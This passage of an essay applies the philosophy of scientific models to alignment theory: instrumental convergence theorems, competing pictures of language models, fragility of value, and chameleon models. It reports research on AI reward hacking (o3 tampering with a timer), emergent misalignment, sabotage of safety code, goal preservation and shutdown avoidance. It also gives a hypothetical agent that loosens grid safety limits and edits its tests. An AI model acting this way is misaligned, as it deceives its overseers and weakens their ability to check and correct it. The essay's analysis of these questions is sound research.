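*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares 2016) divides the universe into regions. The agent values the universe at the sum of its values for the regions, and it chooses the plan whose final state it values most. Suppose that the agent doesn't care about a region containing a meadow, that stripping the meadow yields at least as many resources as it uses, and that those resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. Every optimal plan then takes resources from the meadow. This remains true if the agent cares a little about the meadow, as long as it would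 gain more elsewhere than it would lose there.

In their toy universe, each region is a row of bits, each of which is 1, 0 or burnt. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy, flipping a bit uses one, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible but gives some regions more weight than others. Suppose people live in a region that reads 1010 and want it to stay that way, and the agent's favourite region reads 0000. If the agent cares only about its favourite, it burns all four of the people's bits and makes its own region 1111. It does the same if it values a 1 in the people's region a quarter as much as one in its own. Even an agent that valued both regions equally would change the people's pattern, because it can use a 0 only as fuel or by turning it into a 1.

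MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced this work as being about strategies useful for "most possible ends". The theorems, however, describe what an agent will do if it cares little enough about a region and can use the resources there, not what proportion of possible ends would lead it to do so. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) does address most ends, by drawing the agent's desires at random, so that how much it likes one possible world is independent of how much it likes another. Each world includes what the agent did, so the agent may hate or enjoy stripping meadows, whatever use it has for the materials. Gallow proves that in any one-off choice, such an agent is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse.

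Tarsney reaches a more favourable result in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* His agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events, and its power depends on the range of probability distributions over final outcomes that it can bring about. If one position lets it do everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose that position. Survival usually qualifies, because a living agent could choose to do nothing and so bring about whatever would happen if it were dead.

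The disagreement between Gallow and Tarsney comes largely from how one describes the outcomes. Suppose an agent that leaves the meadow alone ends up with its old workshop, while one that strips it can either keep the workshop or build a factory. If we describe the outcomes without the meadow, keeping the workshop is the same outcome on both paths. Half of random agents then prefer the factory and strip the meadow. The other half have no reason to prefer either path and, on Tarsney's rule for ties, toss a coin. If we include the meadow, there are three outcomes, and the agent leaves the meadow alone only if its favourite is the one where the meadow survives.

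| How we describe the choice | Chance that a random agent strips the meadow |
|---|---|
| Outcomes omit the meadow, and the materials allow a further choice | 75% |
| Outcomes include the meadow, and the materials allow a further choice | 67% |
| Outcomes include the meadow, and there is no further choice | 50% |

The figures assume that the agent never values two different outcomes equally and that its values all come from the same distribution. Under these conditions, Gallow's assumptions and Tarsney's give the same answer in every row. Redescribing shutdown caused the same difficulty for the power-seeking theorems.

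Gallow argues that worlds should record what the agent did, because real acts leave traces and an agent that loves calculating the digits of π may not want to stop to take anyone's atoms. That is fair, but recording acts doesn't make the description of worlds neutral, since trained systems probably care far more about some differences between worlds than others.

### The biases that Gallow found

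Gallow found three ways in which an agent with random desires is predictable. One is that it is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with many possible results is an average, which tends to be middling, while an act with one certain result is more often the best or the worst available. The effect can be modest. In one illustration with three acts, the chances of choosing them are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

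The agent also leans towards choices that lead to further choices. If it can take today's prize or wait and choose from nine later ones, it takes today's only if that is its favourite of the ten, which happens one time in ten. This tendency can lead it to risk its survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either leave the game safely or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to leave.

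Finally, the agent leans towards keeping its desires as they are. Suppose that it can choose between two prizes later, but that changing its desires now would make it certain to choose the first. Changing them gives it one outcome, while keeping them gives it the better of two others, so if it values all three at random, it keeps its desires two times in three. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the general principle behind this bias, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

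Gallow concludes that the thesis is mostly false, partly because people often assume that an agent will pursue whatever would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow won't try to become one because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. Benson-Tilsen and Soares avoid this mistake by requiring that an agent gain at least as many resources as it uses to get them, but their conclusion then depends on how often that happens. They argue that Earth is so rich in energy that stripping it would be worthwhile. Their theorems don't settle whether people could make stripping it take far more resources.

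### Why options often can't be ranked by power

Tarsney proves that no single number for power can predict which of any two options an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose, if we assume only that the agent has goals and that no outcome is favoured in advance. Under the same assumptions, no complete ranking of options by power can do this either.

Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent values the worst at 0 and the best at 1. It can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or boost one outcome to a probability of 25 per cent, leaving about 8 per cent for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please hates one outcome and finds the others perfect. Ruling out the hated outcome is worth 1 to it, and boosting another is worth only 0.92. An agent that is hard to please wants one outcome and finds the rest worthless. Boosting its favourite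 is worth 0.25 to it, and ruling out another is worth only 0.11.

So the ability to avoid things and the ability to achieve things are different kinds of power, and which one most agents prefer depends on whether most are easy or hard to please. A theorist who knows nothing about the agents' goals can't tell which is the case. The ranking of the fruit flies also depended on the measure, but here Tarsney has proved that no better measure exists. To predict more, a theorist has to learn something about the process that produces the goals.

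Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer prefers any other position to that one. Since expected utility changes smoothly with the probabilities, nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, and an agent may run large risks to get it. The hard-to-please agent, if it can otherwise only raise the probability of its favourite outcome to 25 per cent, would accept up to a 75 per cent chance of a worthless outcome. The easy-to-please agent can already secure a perfect result by ruling out the outcome it hates, so it would accept no risk.

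The exception therefore applies most strongly to agents that are far from satisfied. Tarsney also expects it to matter less in a world like the present one, where even the strongest actors can't hope for anything like absolute power. And one agent can have absolute power without leaving others with none. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would give way to anyone who asked for a different topping, each has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and refuse to give way, gaining power is at least partly a matter of taking it from others.

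### What the three models share

| | Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Gallow | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Separate regions and a stock of resources | Any one-off decision, and some sequences of choices | Any finite tree of choices and chance events |
| The agent's goals | Any that give little weight to the region in question | Random, and possibly about its own acts | Random, and about final outcomes |
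| Conclusion | The best plans take cheap, useful resources | Mostly false, apart from three biases | Partly true, but power often can't rank the options |

All three models favour positions that leave the agent more options, provided it loses nothing it cares about in getting there. They conflict over how much of the original thesis this supports. One could read them as a set of the kind Levins described. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have a definite result about an artificial universe, while Tarsney's model covers every finite decision but often gives no answer. But none of these theorists proposed keeping the models side by side. Tarsney offers a more general theory than the earlier ones, and Gallow mainly wants to show how little follows from them.

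The three models' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent models would be, because the agent in each one maximizes expected utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that literal maximization is intractable in any realistic environment and would require near-omniscience. They expect a powerful system that approximates it to strip a region of its resources if it can figure out how, but they say their model can't show when a limited agent would start to do so.

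The usual defence of the assumption is that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can be exploited, so training should eliminate such agents. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up where it began, but poorer. Tarsney is sceptical of this argument but uses the assumption because it is standard in the field. If the assumption has a 20 per cent chance of being badly wrong about trained systems, adding more models that use it can't reduce that chance.

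Levins faced a similar situation in 1966, when he noticed that his first two models of species in uncertain environments both relied on optimization and ignored genetics. He could use them to work out which population would do best, but not whether evolution would produce it. So he added the model with a single gene and got the same answer without assuming that the population reaches its optimum.

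Alignment theorists have begun to do the same. Turner and Tadepalli showed that agents can choose badly and still tend to avoid shutdown, so the result doesn't depend on strict maximization. The doubtful assumption is that the agent has settled preferences and acts on them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also drops the random goals. It argues from premises about persistence that people's ability to override the agent is a liability whatever the agent wants. By its own account, the argument establishes an incentive but not its size, so it yields no prediction. It also still assumes a capable agent that pursues a goal.

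Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on what desires future AI systems are likely to have, and on whether they will have any.

### Three pictures of a language model

Companies build a language model by training a neural network to predict text, then train it further on examples and rewards until it behaves like a helpful assistant. Researchers disagree about what this training produces.

On one picture, the network becomes a reward maximizer, pursuing reward itself or a stand-in for it, such as a test score. Of the three pictures, this one is closest to the agents in the theorems. Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, argued against it in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). On his view, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, so training produces a bundle of learned habits that particular situations trigger. *Simulators* (2022), published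 under the name janus, proposed a third picture, in which a network that has learned to predict text can simulate the characters who might have written it. Further training then makes one character, the assistant, much more likely than the others.

The pictures differ over how training on one task affects behaviour on others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user had not asked for, then asked it a selected set of open questions unrelated to code. About 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile, for example that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers. In the version published in *Nature* in January 2026, the rate reached 50 per cent for some models. The hostile answers did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for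 insecure code for a computer security class.

Treating the network as a simulator explains this best. Suppose that it starts with a 99.9 per cent probability for a helpful character and 0.1 per cent for a malicious one. The helpful character slips a security hole into someone's code once in 100 times, and the malicious one does it half the time. After two examples of such code, the malicious character's probability rises to 71 per cent. If the user wants insecure code for a class, both characters will write it, so the examples are no evidence of which one is speaking. By contrast, neither a habit of writing insecure code nor a desire for reward has any obvious connection with opinions about enslaving people.

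This picture is an idealization too. By the same arithmetic, 6,000 examples should have left nothing of the helpful character, but GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most of the questions.

Other evidence favours the reward maximizer. The non-profit evaluator METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks, where it could see the code that scored it. On a broader set of mostly software tasks, the figure was under 1 per cent. Once, o3 tampered with the timer that measured its program's speed. When METR asked it ten times whether the user wanted such behaviour, it said no every time. We wouldn't expect a simulated helpful assistant to do what it knows the user doesn't want. One can always say that the network was simulating a character who cheats knowingly, but choosing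 the character after seeing the behaviour doesn't predict that behaviour.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative of the three experiments. The researchers gave an Anthropic model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then rewarded it on real training tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also tried to sabotage code for AI safety research in 12 per cent of trials, though nobody had rewarded it for sabotage. When the researchers repeated the training with a line in the instructions that presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its other misaligned behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

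| Finding | Reward maximizer | Bundle of habits | Simulator of characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 cheats far more often where it can see the scoring code | Expected | Expected if it practised on similar tasks | Needs a character who cheats knowingly |
| Training on insecure code leads to hostile answers about other things | Unexplained | Unexplained | Expected |
| Permission to cheat removes most of the other misbehaviour | Unexplained, since the reward is the same | Possible, if the habit becomes tied to the permission | Expected |
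| Ordinary safety training improves the cheating model's chat but not its work as an agent | Possible, if it behaves well only where training checks | Expected | Unexplained |

The last row also comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues. Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but the model still misbehaved on agentic tasks. We would expect this if the model's habits depend on the situation.

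### Complements or rivals?

Levins distinguished alternative models of the same phenomenon from complementary ones, which deal with different aspects of a problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues in effect treated the three pictures as complementary when choosing remedies. They found that three measures worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and presenting cheating as acceptable. One would try the first with a reward maximizer, the second with a bundle of habits, and the third with a simulator. Someone who relied on only one picture might have missed two of these measures.

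The three pictures conflict, however, when researchers use them to predict what a more capable system will do. Suppose that a system could get the highest possible score by disabling the people who check its work, in a situation unlike anything in its training. A reward maximizer will disable them if it expects to succeed. A bundle of habits will do whatever it learned to do in the most similar familiar situation, and a simulator will do what its current character would do. Turner wrote to refute the first prediction. Researchers design experiments to find out which picture is right, or which is right after which kind of training, and they try to resolve conflicts between the pictures, as chemists did with haemoglobin.

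A combined account may turn out to be right. Training on text might supply the characters, later training might add habits, and the pursuit of reward might appear only after long training on scored tasks. These would then be parts of one account, and its builders would have to say how much each part contributes at each stage. Companies have since replaced the AI models used in these experiments, so the proportions may already have changed.

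Until someone works that out, forecasters can look for predictions that all three pictures share. One is that rewarding a system for cheating will make it cheat more often on similar tasks. The claim is modest, but agreement on it is stronger evidence than the agreement among the formal models of instrumental convergence, because a reward maximizer, a bundle of habits and a simulator would each cheat for a different reason, and only the reward maximizer needs a goal.

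## Models of what is possible, with no existing system to describe

So far, every test of an idealization has assumed that the model describes an actual system. But biologists and economists also study models that describe no actual system, and Rohwer and Rice argue that the idealizations in them fit none of Weisberg's three kinds. Much of alignment theory is similar because it is about systems that do not exist yet.

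### Hawks and Doves

Animals of the same species often compete for food, mates or territory without fighting to the death. This puzzled biologists, because a fierce animal that wins its fights should leave more offspring. The usual explanation was group selection, the idea that restraint evolved because it helped species survive. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price asked whether selection acting on individuals could produce restraint by itself.

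In the Hawk-Dove game, a Hawk fights until it is injured or its opponent retreats. A Dove only displays, and retreats if its opponent attacks. Two Doves share the prize, while two Hawks each have an even chance of winning it or being injured. Suppose the prize adds 2 to an animal's reproductive success and an injury subtracts 4. The average change for a Hawk that meets another Hawk is then 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.

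| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| A Hawk gets | −1 | 2 |
| A Dove gets | 0 | 1 |

A single Hawk among Doves gets 2 from each contest while the others get 1, so Hawks spread. A single Dove among Hawks gets 0 while the others get −1, so Doves spread. If a fraction h of the population are Hawks, a Hawk expects 2 − 3h and a Dove expects 1 − h. These are equal when h is one half, so the population settles at half Hawks and half Doves. Only a quarter of contests are then between two Hawks, and the rest end without injury. Each animal gets 0.5 on average but would get 1 if all were Doves, so this outcome isn't for the good of the species.

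Rohwer and Rice count seven idealizations in the game. The population is infinite, its members reproduce asexually and meet at random, and they always compete in pairs. Opponents are evenly matched, the payoffs never change, and winning translates perfectly into offspring.

One model is enough to show that individual selection could produce restraint in fights, so the idealizations in Maynard Smith and Price's model are not multiple-models idealizations. They make the mathematics easier, as Galilean idealizations do, but a faster computer would be no reason to remove them. Biologists see restraint in very different species, and a model that included one species' mating habits would apply to fewer of them. Rohwer and Rice also deny that the idealizations are minimalist, because Maynard Smith and Price were not trying to represent the core causes of restraint in any real population.

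A minimalist could answer that real populations differ in detail but share a type of selection that is a difference-making cause in Strevens's sense, and that the game represents this type accurately. Rohwer and Rice reply that the populations are probably too varied to share a set of core causes, even described abstractly. They add that no real population undergoes the type of selection in the game.

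The second part of this reply would also rule out Boyle's law as a minimalist explanation, yet physicists use it as one even though no gas is free of collisions. A model's purpose depends on what the modeler claims, as it did with the spring model of a chemical bond. The philosopher Elliott Sober called the Hawk-Dove model a plausible explanation of why populations behave as they do, and anyone who agrees needs the evidence about those populations that a minimalist explanation requires. Maynard Smith and Price made a weaker claim. They wanted to know whether individual selection could account for restraint "even in theory", and for that purpose the game doesn't have to represent any real population.

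Rohwer and Rice call this fourth kind hypothetical pattern idealization. They say such a model is explanatory without being an explanation. It gives people a true belief that helps answer a why-question, in this case that restraint doesn't require group selection, but it doesn't show what caused restraint in any particular species.

### Possible causes and benchmarks

Mäki treats describing what is possible as one more function of idealization and calls the result a how-possibly model. An example is the economist Carl Menger's account of how money could have emerged from barter among self-interested traders, without any government. Several such accounts can be correct at once, because each describes only a possible cause. Mäki requires a how-possibly model to be consistent with what people know about nature, human thinking and society, not just logically possible.

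Mäki adds that people can use a how-possibly model in design, to explore what might produce or sustain a system they want to build. Such models can also matter to policy. If segregation can arise among people who don't want it, as in Schelling's model, a city has less reason to assume that its segregated districts reflect its residents' wishes.

A benchmark, like von Thünen's rings, needs no target for a different reason, because its user only asks why real things depart from it. An engine that runs between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most 50 per cent of its heat into work. If a real engine manages 35 per cent, an engineer can look for the missing 15 points in friction and leaking heat without anyone having to build one that reaches 50 per cent.

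AIXI, Hutter's extension of Solomonoff's ideal predictor, is a benchmark of this kind for intelligence. Like the predictor, it considers every environment that a program could generate, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses the same idea to score other agents by their expected reward averaged over all these environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction, so the score measures how far any other agent falls short.

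Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use AIXI as the upper end of a scale that runs from human-level AI to superintelligence. They want to bound future systems from above as well as extrapolate from present ones. They admit that the theory is far from practice, and compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a modern engine. Nobody can compute AIXI's actions or another agent's exact score. Some algorithms approach AIXI as they get more computing power, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains.

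A more basic problem is that the benchmark depends on a choice the theorist makes. The weights vary with the programming language, or more exactly the universal Turing machine, used to decide what counts as simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much this choice can matter. Suppose 99.9 per cent of the weight goes to an environment in which one first action brings full reward forever and every other first action brings none. An agent's first action then determines whether it scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, whatever it does later. A theorist can choose the environment so that an AIXI built with different weights starts with a wrong action. With a suitable choice of weights, even an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

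Prediction doesn't have this weakness, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. But an agent that acts may never discover its mistake, since its initial beliefs can keep it from trying anything else. Leike and Hutter regard the weights in their examples as unnatural, but nobody has found a natural choice to replace them. They conclude that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but only relative to a choice of machine. By contrast, the limit on a heat engine's efficiency depends only on two temperatures, which engineers can measure.

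AIXI remains useful for identifying what it leaves out. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare it to someone playing a video game, who affects the game but is not inside it. To bring the agent inside, they studied a version that predicts its own actions along with its observations. They proved that if an adversary picks the actions, this version can fail to learn an environment that only repeats each action back. An adjustment to its probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment. They don't know whether the agent would ever fail this way when it chooses its own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also addresses the gap between AIXI and agents that live among other agents.

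### What a model of an unbuilt system owes its readers

Biologists can check the Hawk-Dove game against the behavior of deer, but alignment theorists have no superhuman system to observe. Such a system may never exist, and the decisions engineers make after reading the theory partly determine whether it will.

A possibility result can still refute a general claim, such as the claim that restraint requires group selection or that any AI system that passes a certain test is safe, because one counterexample is enough. The counterexample can be as artificial as the theorist likes, provided that the general claim covers it. To support a forecast, the theorist should also say how wide a range of conditions the result holds under, and whether the systems that companies are now building fall within that range.

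The Hawk-Dove game does well on the first part of this test. Some restraint appears whenever the cost of injury exceeds the value of the prize, and the stable share of Hawks is the prize divided by the cost. If the cost is 20 instead of 4, only 10 per cent are Hawks and 1 per cent of contests are fights between two Hawks. If it is 2.2, those figures are 91 and 83 per cent. So restraint is possible over a wide range of costs, but it is common only when the cost of injury is well above the value of the prize. Biologists can investigate whether that is true in a real species.

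### An agent whose values are almost right

Eliezer Yudkowsky called human value fragile in 2009, meaning that a slightly altered version of it, pursued hard enough, would produce a world that people find worthless. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) turned this claim into a family of theorems in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their model, researchers train an agent until its values pass a test of similarity to human values, and the agent then optimizes the world with increasing power. The agent's values are catastrophic if human value falls to its minimum as this power grows without limit, wherever the agent starts and however it optimizes.

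In their example, an agent controls two railway switches. People want both trains to go straight, and if both turn, they crash.

| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent agrees with people about the value of three of the four settings. Suppose it chooses each setting with a probability proportional to e^(kv), where v is the value the agent gives that setting and k is the agent's optimizing power. With k = 0 it is equally likely to choose any setting, and the expected value to people is 0.5. With k = 10 it crashes the trains 70 per cent of the time, and the expected value to people falls to 0.26. With k = 50 it crashes them 99 per cent of the time.

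The first theorem covers worlds with finitely many states, none of which people consider perfect. One error about a single state is then enough to allow catastrophic values. Twenty switches have over a million settings, so agreement on 99.9999 per cent of them is not a guarantee. The result is much milder if people do consider some states perfect. Catastrophic values then have to be wrong about every perfect state and at least one more. With 1,000 states, of which 300 are perfect, the agent would have to be wrong about 301. (An agent with fewer errors might still rate a disaster as highly as a perfect state and choose the disaster, but it would not be certain to.)

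In the second theorem, the states vary continuously, like the positions of atoms in a box. The researchers sample states and require that the agent's values rarely differ from people's by more than some tolerance. Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic values pass this test, whatever people value and however strict the test is. They construct such values by slightly lowering the highest human values and adding a thin spike at the worst state, so that it becomes the agent's favourite. A thin enough spike will almost never contain a sampled state. A second spike, which keeps the agent's lowest value at zero, can be just as thin. If the researchers checked the worst state directly, the spike could go right beside it, where things are almost as bad.

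The third theorem is about an agent that cares about everything people care about but weighs those things differently. A restaurant's agent might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet serve as many meals as possible with no satisfaction. The agent's favourite state could be the one people like least among those where nothing can improve without something else getting worse.

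Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they show only that catastrophic values exist, and that the values in their spike proof are not particularly natural. To say how likely such values are, a theorist would need a probability for each set of values that training might produce. Cross and colleagues suggest giving simpler values more weight, but point out that the choice of universal Turing machine can then make the probability of any one set of values arbitrarily large or small. Leike and Hutter found the same difficulty with AIXI.

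On the first part of the test, the second theorem covers every continuous human value function and every degree of strictness, but it proves only that at least one bad agent passes in each case. It is unknown how many of the agents that pass are bad. There is evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions, which counts against isolated spikes. But image classifiers can be confidently wrong about pictures found by deliberate search, so trained networks do make narrow errors.

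Companies test existing systems on samples before release, as in the model, so the theorem refutes any claim that agreement on samples guarantees safety. But nobody gives a current system a fixed value function and then unlimited power to optimize it. The theorem also leaves open how much power an agent would need to find a spike. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that optimize less, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from among the best options instead of always taking the very best. If a spike covers a millionth of the states and a quantilizer picks from its top 1 per cent, its chance of landing on the spike is at most 1 in 10,000.

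### An objective fixed in advance

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) look for conditions under which virtually every objective, not just some, leads a capable agent to disaster. The objectives are consequentialist, meaning that they reward outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. The designer fixes the objective in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy that scores highest on that objective.

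Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots. A robot with an untrained neural network falls over and does no harm. A superintelligent robot that pursues a random objective might rearrange the whole world to suit it. People value the first outcome much more than the second. Performance counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the two, so the danger in this model comes from competence rather than incompetence.

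In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its objective rewards fewer outages and more simulation tests passed. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could forbid this trick once they knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such tricks to list in advance.

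Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that the objective must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold on average:

bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the best chance that a capable agent has, averaged over possible environments, of bringing about any one particular outcome. The designer doesn't know which outcomes will be within reach, so a small p means rating a long list of them. D depends on the threshold t and on a number q, which is the average value of pursuing a random objective plus half its standard deviation:

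D = t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))

If t is 0.5 and q is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. If p is one in a billion, the minimum is about 290 megabytes. A company could handle an objective of either size.

Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by assuming that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the list contains millions or billions of outcomes. With t at 0.5, however, D grows by only about half a bit each time q halves, so q would have to halve about 16 trillion times for D to reach a terabyte. That is conceivable if almost every detailed future is worthless to people, just as almost every random arrangement of pixels is noise. But the conclusion then depends on how rare acceptable futures are, which the theorem doesn't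 establish.

The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives the agent no information about the value of any other, which Marklund and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A second version groups outcomes into clusters whose members are equally good. They argue that this hardly helps, but their argument depends heavily on the assumption that the outcomes in a cluster are either all within reach or all out of reach. Suppose people feel the same about every future in which the agent leaves the grid alone, and the agent could nearly always bring about one of them. Then p is close to 1, and the minimum falls from millions of bits to two or three. A defender could reply that "leaving the grid alone" is hard to define in terms of outcomes, which may be true but is a different argument from the one in the theorem.

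Unlike Cross and colleagues, Marklund and colleagues make a claim about what tends to happen, though only under their conditions. In their abstract, they apply the results to any objective that modern industrial development produces. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they acknowledge that developers often stop training early and then freeze the system, which therefore isn't explicitly optimizing an objective once people use it. They leave to future work whether such a system might behave as if it were.

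Under the test for unbuilt systems, the theorem covers every objective with too little information, but only for an agent that knows its environment, optimizes perfectly and never receives a corrected objective. Most current systems do not meet these conditions. Developers also revise objectives between versions, and Marklund and colleagues recommend revising them continuously. They also prove that if the designer limits how hard an agent optimizes, even a tiny amount of information about people's preferences can let it do better than an untrained agent. A system would come closer to the theorem's dangerous conditions if its developers let it keep learning about the world after release while its objective stayed the same.

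## Models defended for one purpose and used for another

The abstract of Marklund and colleagues' paper makes a stronger claim than the paper's conclusion supports. Paul Pfleiderer, a finance professor at Stanford, has studied what happens when claims like this spread. His essay on the subject appeared in Spanish as *Camaleones* (2014) and in English as *Chameleons* (2020).

### Chameleon models in finance

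Pfleiderer notes that a skilled modeler can derive a very wide range of results by choosing the right assumptions, and compares this to a researcher reporting only the data that support a conclusion. He does not object to working backwards from a result to its assumptions, since this can show what the result depends on. But because modelers have so much freedom in choosing assumptions, the existence of a model that implies a claim is hardly any evidence that the claim is true.

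Pfleiderer uses the term "bookshelf model" for a model that shows what follows from a set of assumptions. Before people use one to explain the economy or advise a government, he wants them to filter it by asking whether its assumptions roughly fit what is already known and whether it leaves out anything important. A model of auctions in which all bidders are identical and equally well informed may be good mathematics, but a government should not use it to design a sale of radio frequencies.

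Pfleiderer calls a model a chameleon when its users avoid checking its assumptions against the real world. They present its conclusion as bearing on the real world, but if someone challenges the assumptions, they reply that it is only a theoretical exercise. He adds that models have no motives, and become chameleons only through the people who build or cite them.

Pfleiderer's main example is a 2012 paper by Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz, whose title described high leverage as optimal for banks. A highly leveraged bank runs mostly on borrowed money, such as deposits, and has little of its owners' money to absorb losses. DeAngelo and Stulz said in their introduction that they had left out taxes, deposit insurance and conflicts of interest. Their main results also assume that the bank's assets carry no risk. The best bank in the model borrows everything because the model leaves out the dangers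 of borrowing and keeps one benefit. Pfleiderer invents a companion paper by "Bacardi and Mondavi", who ignore liver disease and drunk driving and conclude that people should drink during all their waking hours.

In September 2013 *The Economist* reported that DeAngelo and Stulz had shown that banks do better with high leverage, and argued that making banks hold more capital is not always wise. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, highlights Pfleiderer's account of how this happens. "Q shows that X" is short for "Q shows that X follows from certain assumptions", but some people start to treat X as a plausible statement about the world. Sceptics who question the assumptions hear that all models are unrealistic, or that X is an empirical matter and must be taken seriously until tests refute it.

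The fault is making a claim for one purpose and defending it by the weaker standard of another. A valid derivation is enough to show what follows from a set of assumptions, but advice to real banks on how to fund themselves needs a result that still holds when the model includes risk, taxes and deposit insurance. DeAngelo and Stulz had the derivation, and *The Economist* used it as advice about real banks. This can happen without dishonesty, because one person may make the claim and another the defence.

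Another of Pfleiderer's examples applies the filter without any new data. Douglas Diamond and Raghuram Rajan built a model in which a bank's managers could threaten to stop using their skills unless investors paid them more. The managers hold back because depositors would rush to withdraw their money. Pfleiderer praises Diamond and Rajan for presenting this as pure theory, but others cite it as evidence that short-term debt disciplines real bankers. In 2012 JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion on one trader's positions, and its creditors did not panic. Its chief executive could therefore have demanded a bonus of that size without starting a run, so fear of a run can't be what stops him.

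Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, reply that economists should test doubtful models against data wherever possible instead of rejecting them beforehand. Pfleiderer thinks that decisive tests of economic causes are rare. Some people told him that whether debt disciplines managers is an empirical question, but most of them rolled their eyes when he asked them to describe a decisive test. He accepts that physicists were right to keep quantum mechanics, although its assumptions seem to violate common sense, because experiments have confirmed its predictions to many decimal places. Alignment theorists have no comparable record of predictions, so they depend more on the filter than economists do.

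### How Turner presented the power-seeking theorems

The title "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power" is more careful than the bank paper's title, because it names its main idealization, the optimal policy. But most readers will take "tend to" as a forecast and "power" as control over others. In the paper, "tend to" refers to a count of rearranged reward functions, and "power" means the ability to achieve many goals. A title as frank as the one Pfleiderer proposed for the bank paper might be "Optimal policies keep their options open for most rearrangements of their rewards, in environments with certain symmetries".

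In their introduction, Turner and colleagues warn that power-seeking agents might gain power over humans. They repeat Marvin Minsky's story of a machine that turns the planet and everyone on it into computing resources to prove a theorem. They call optimal policies a reasonable formalization of "highly intelligent agents" and conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at other people's expense. But they also say they make no claims about when large-scale power-seeking could become plausible, and they expect others to extend the theory to learned policies. They state the limits of their results most plainly in the conclusion, which says the results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent agents will seek power.

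One critic told Turner in an online discussion that the paper's title could still suggest that it proves a core argument for existential risk from AI. The critic added that an influential sceptic of AI safety had already read an earlier version as a formalization of the instrumental convergence thesis. The critic also advised people not to cite the paper as a formal proof. Turner agreed with the advice but thought the warning was no longer needed, because the paper's claims were now more carefully hedged than those in most other work he could recall.

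The critic also wanted a simple description of the environments that the theorems cover. The critic argued that if even one ghost in Pac-Man moves at random, no player can be sure of reaching any particular ending, so the environment lacks the exact symmetry that the theorem requires. Survival might still be optimal for most reward functions in that game, but the theorem would not prove it. Turner conceded that the paper should explain more clearly when the results apply.

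Turner drew stronger conclusions outside the paper. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he relied on it when he said he thought very few objectives would lead a maximizing AI system to a non-catastrophic outcome. The theorems are about keeping options open, not about catastrophe. When he explained the results online, he listed their assumptions, warned readers to be careful about applying the results to deployed systems, and acknowledged that designers are far more likely to choose some reward functions than others. He nevertheless wrote that the theory was beginning to explain why alignment is so hard by default. That conclusion depends on weighting reward functions equally, which he had just admitted was unrealistic, so he came close to using the model as a chameleon.

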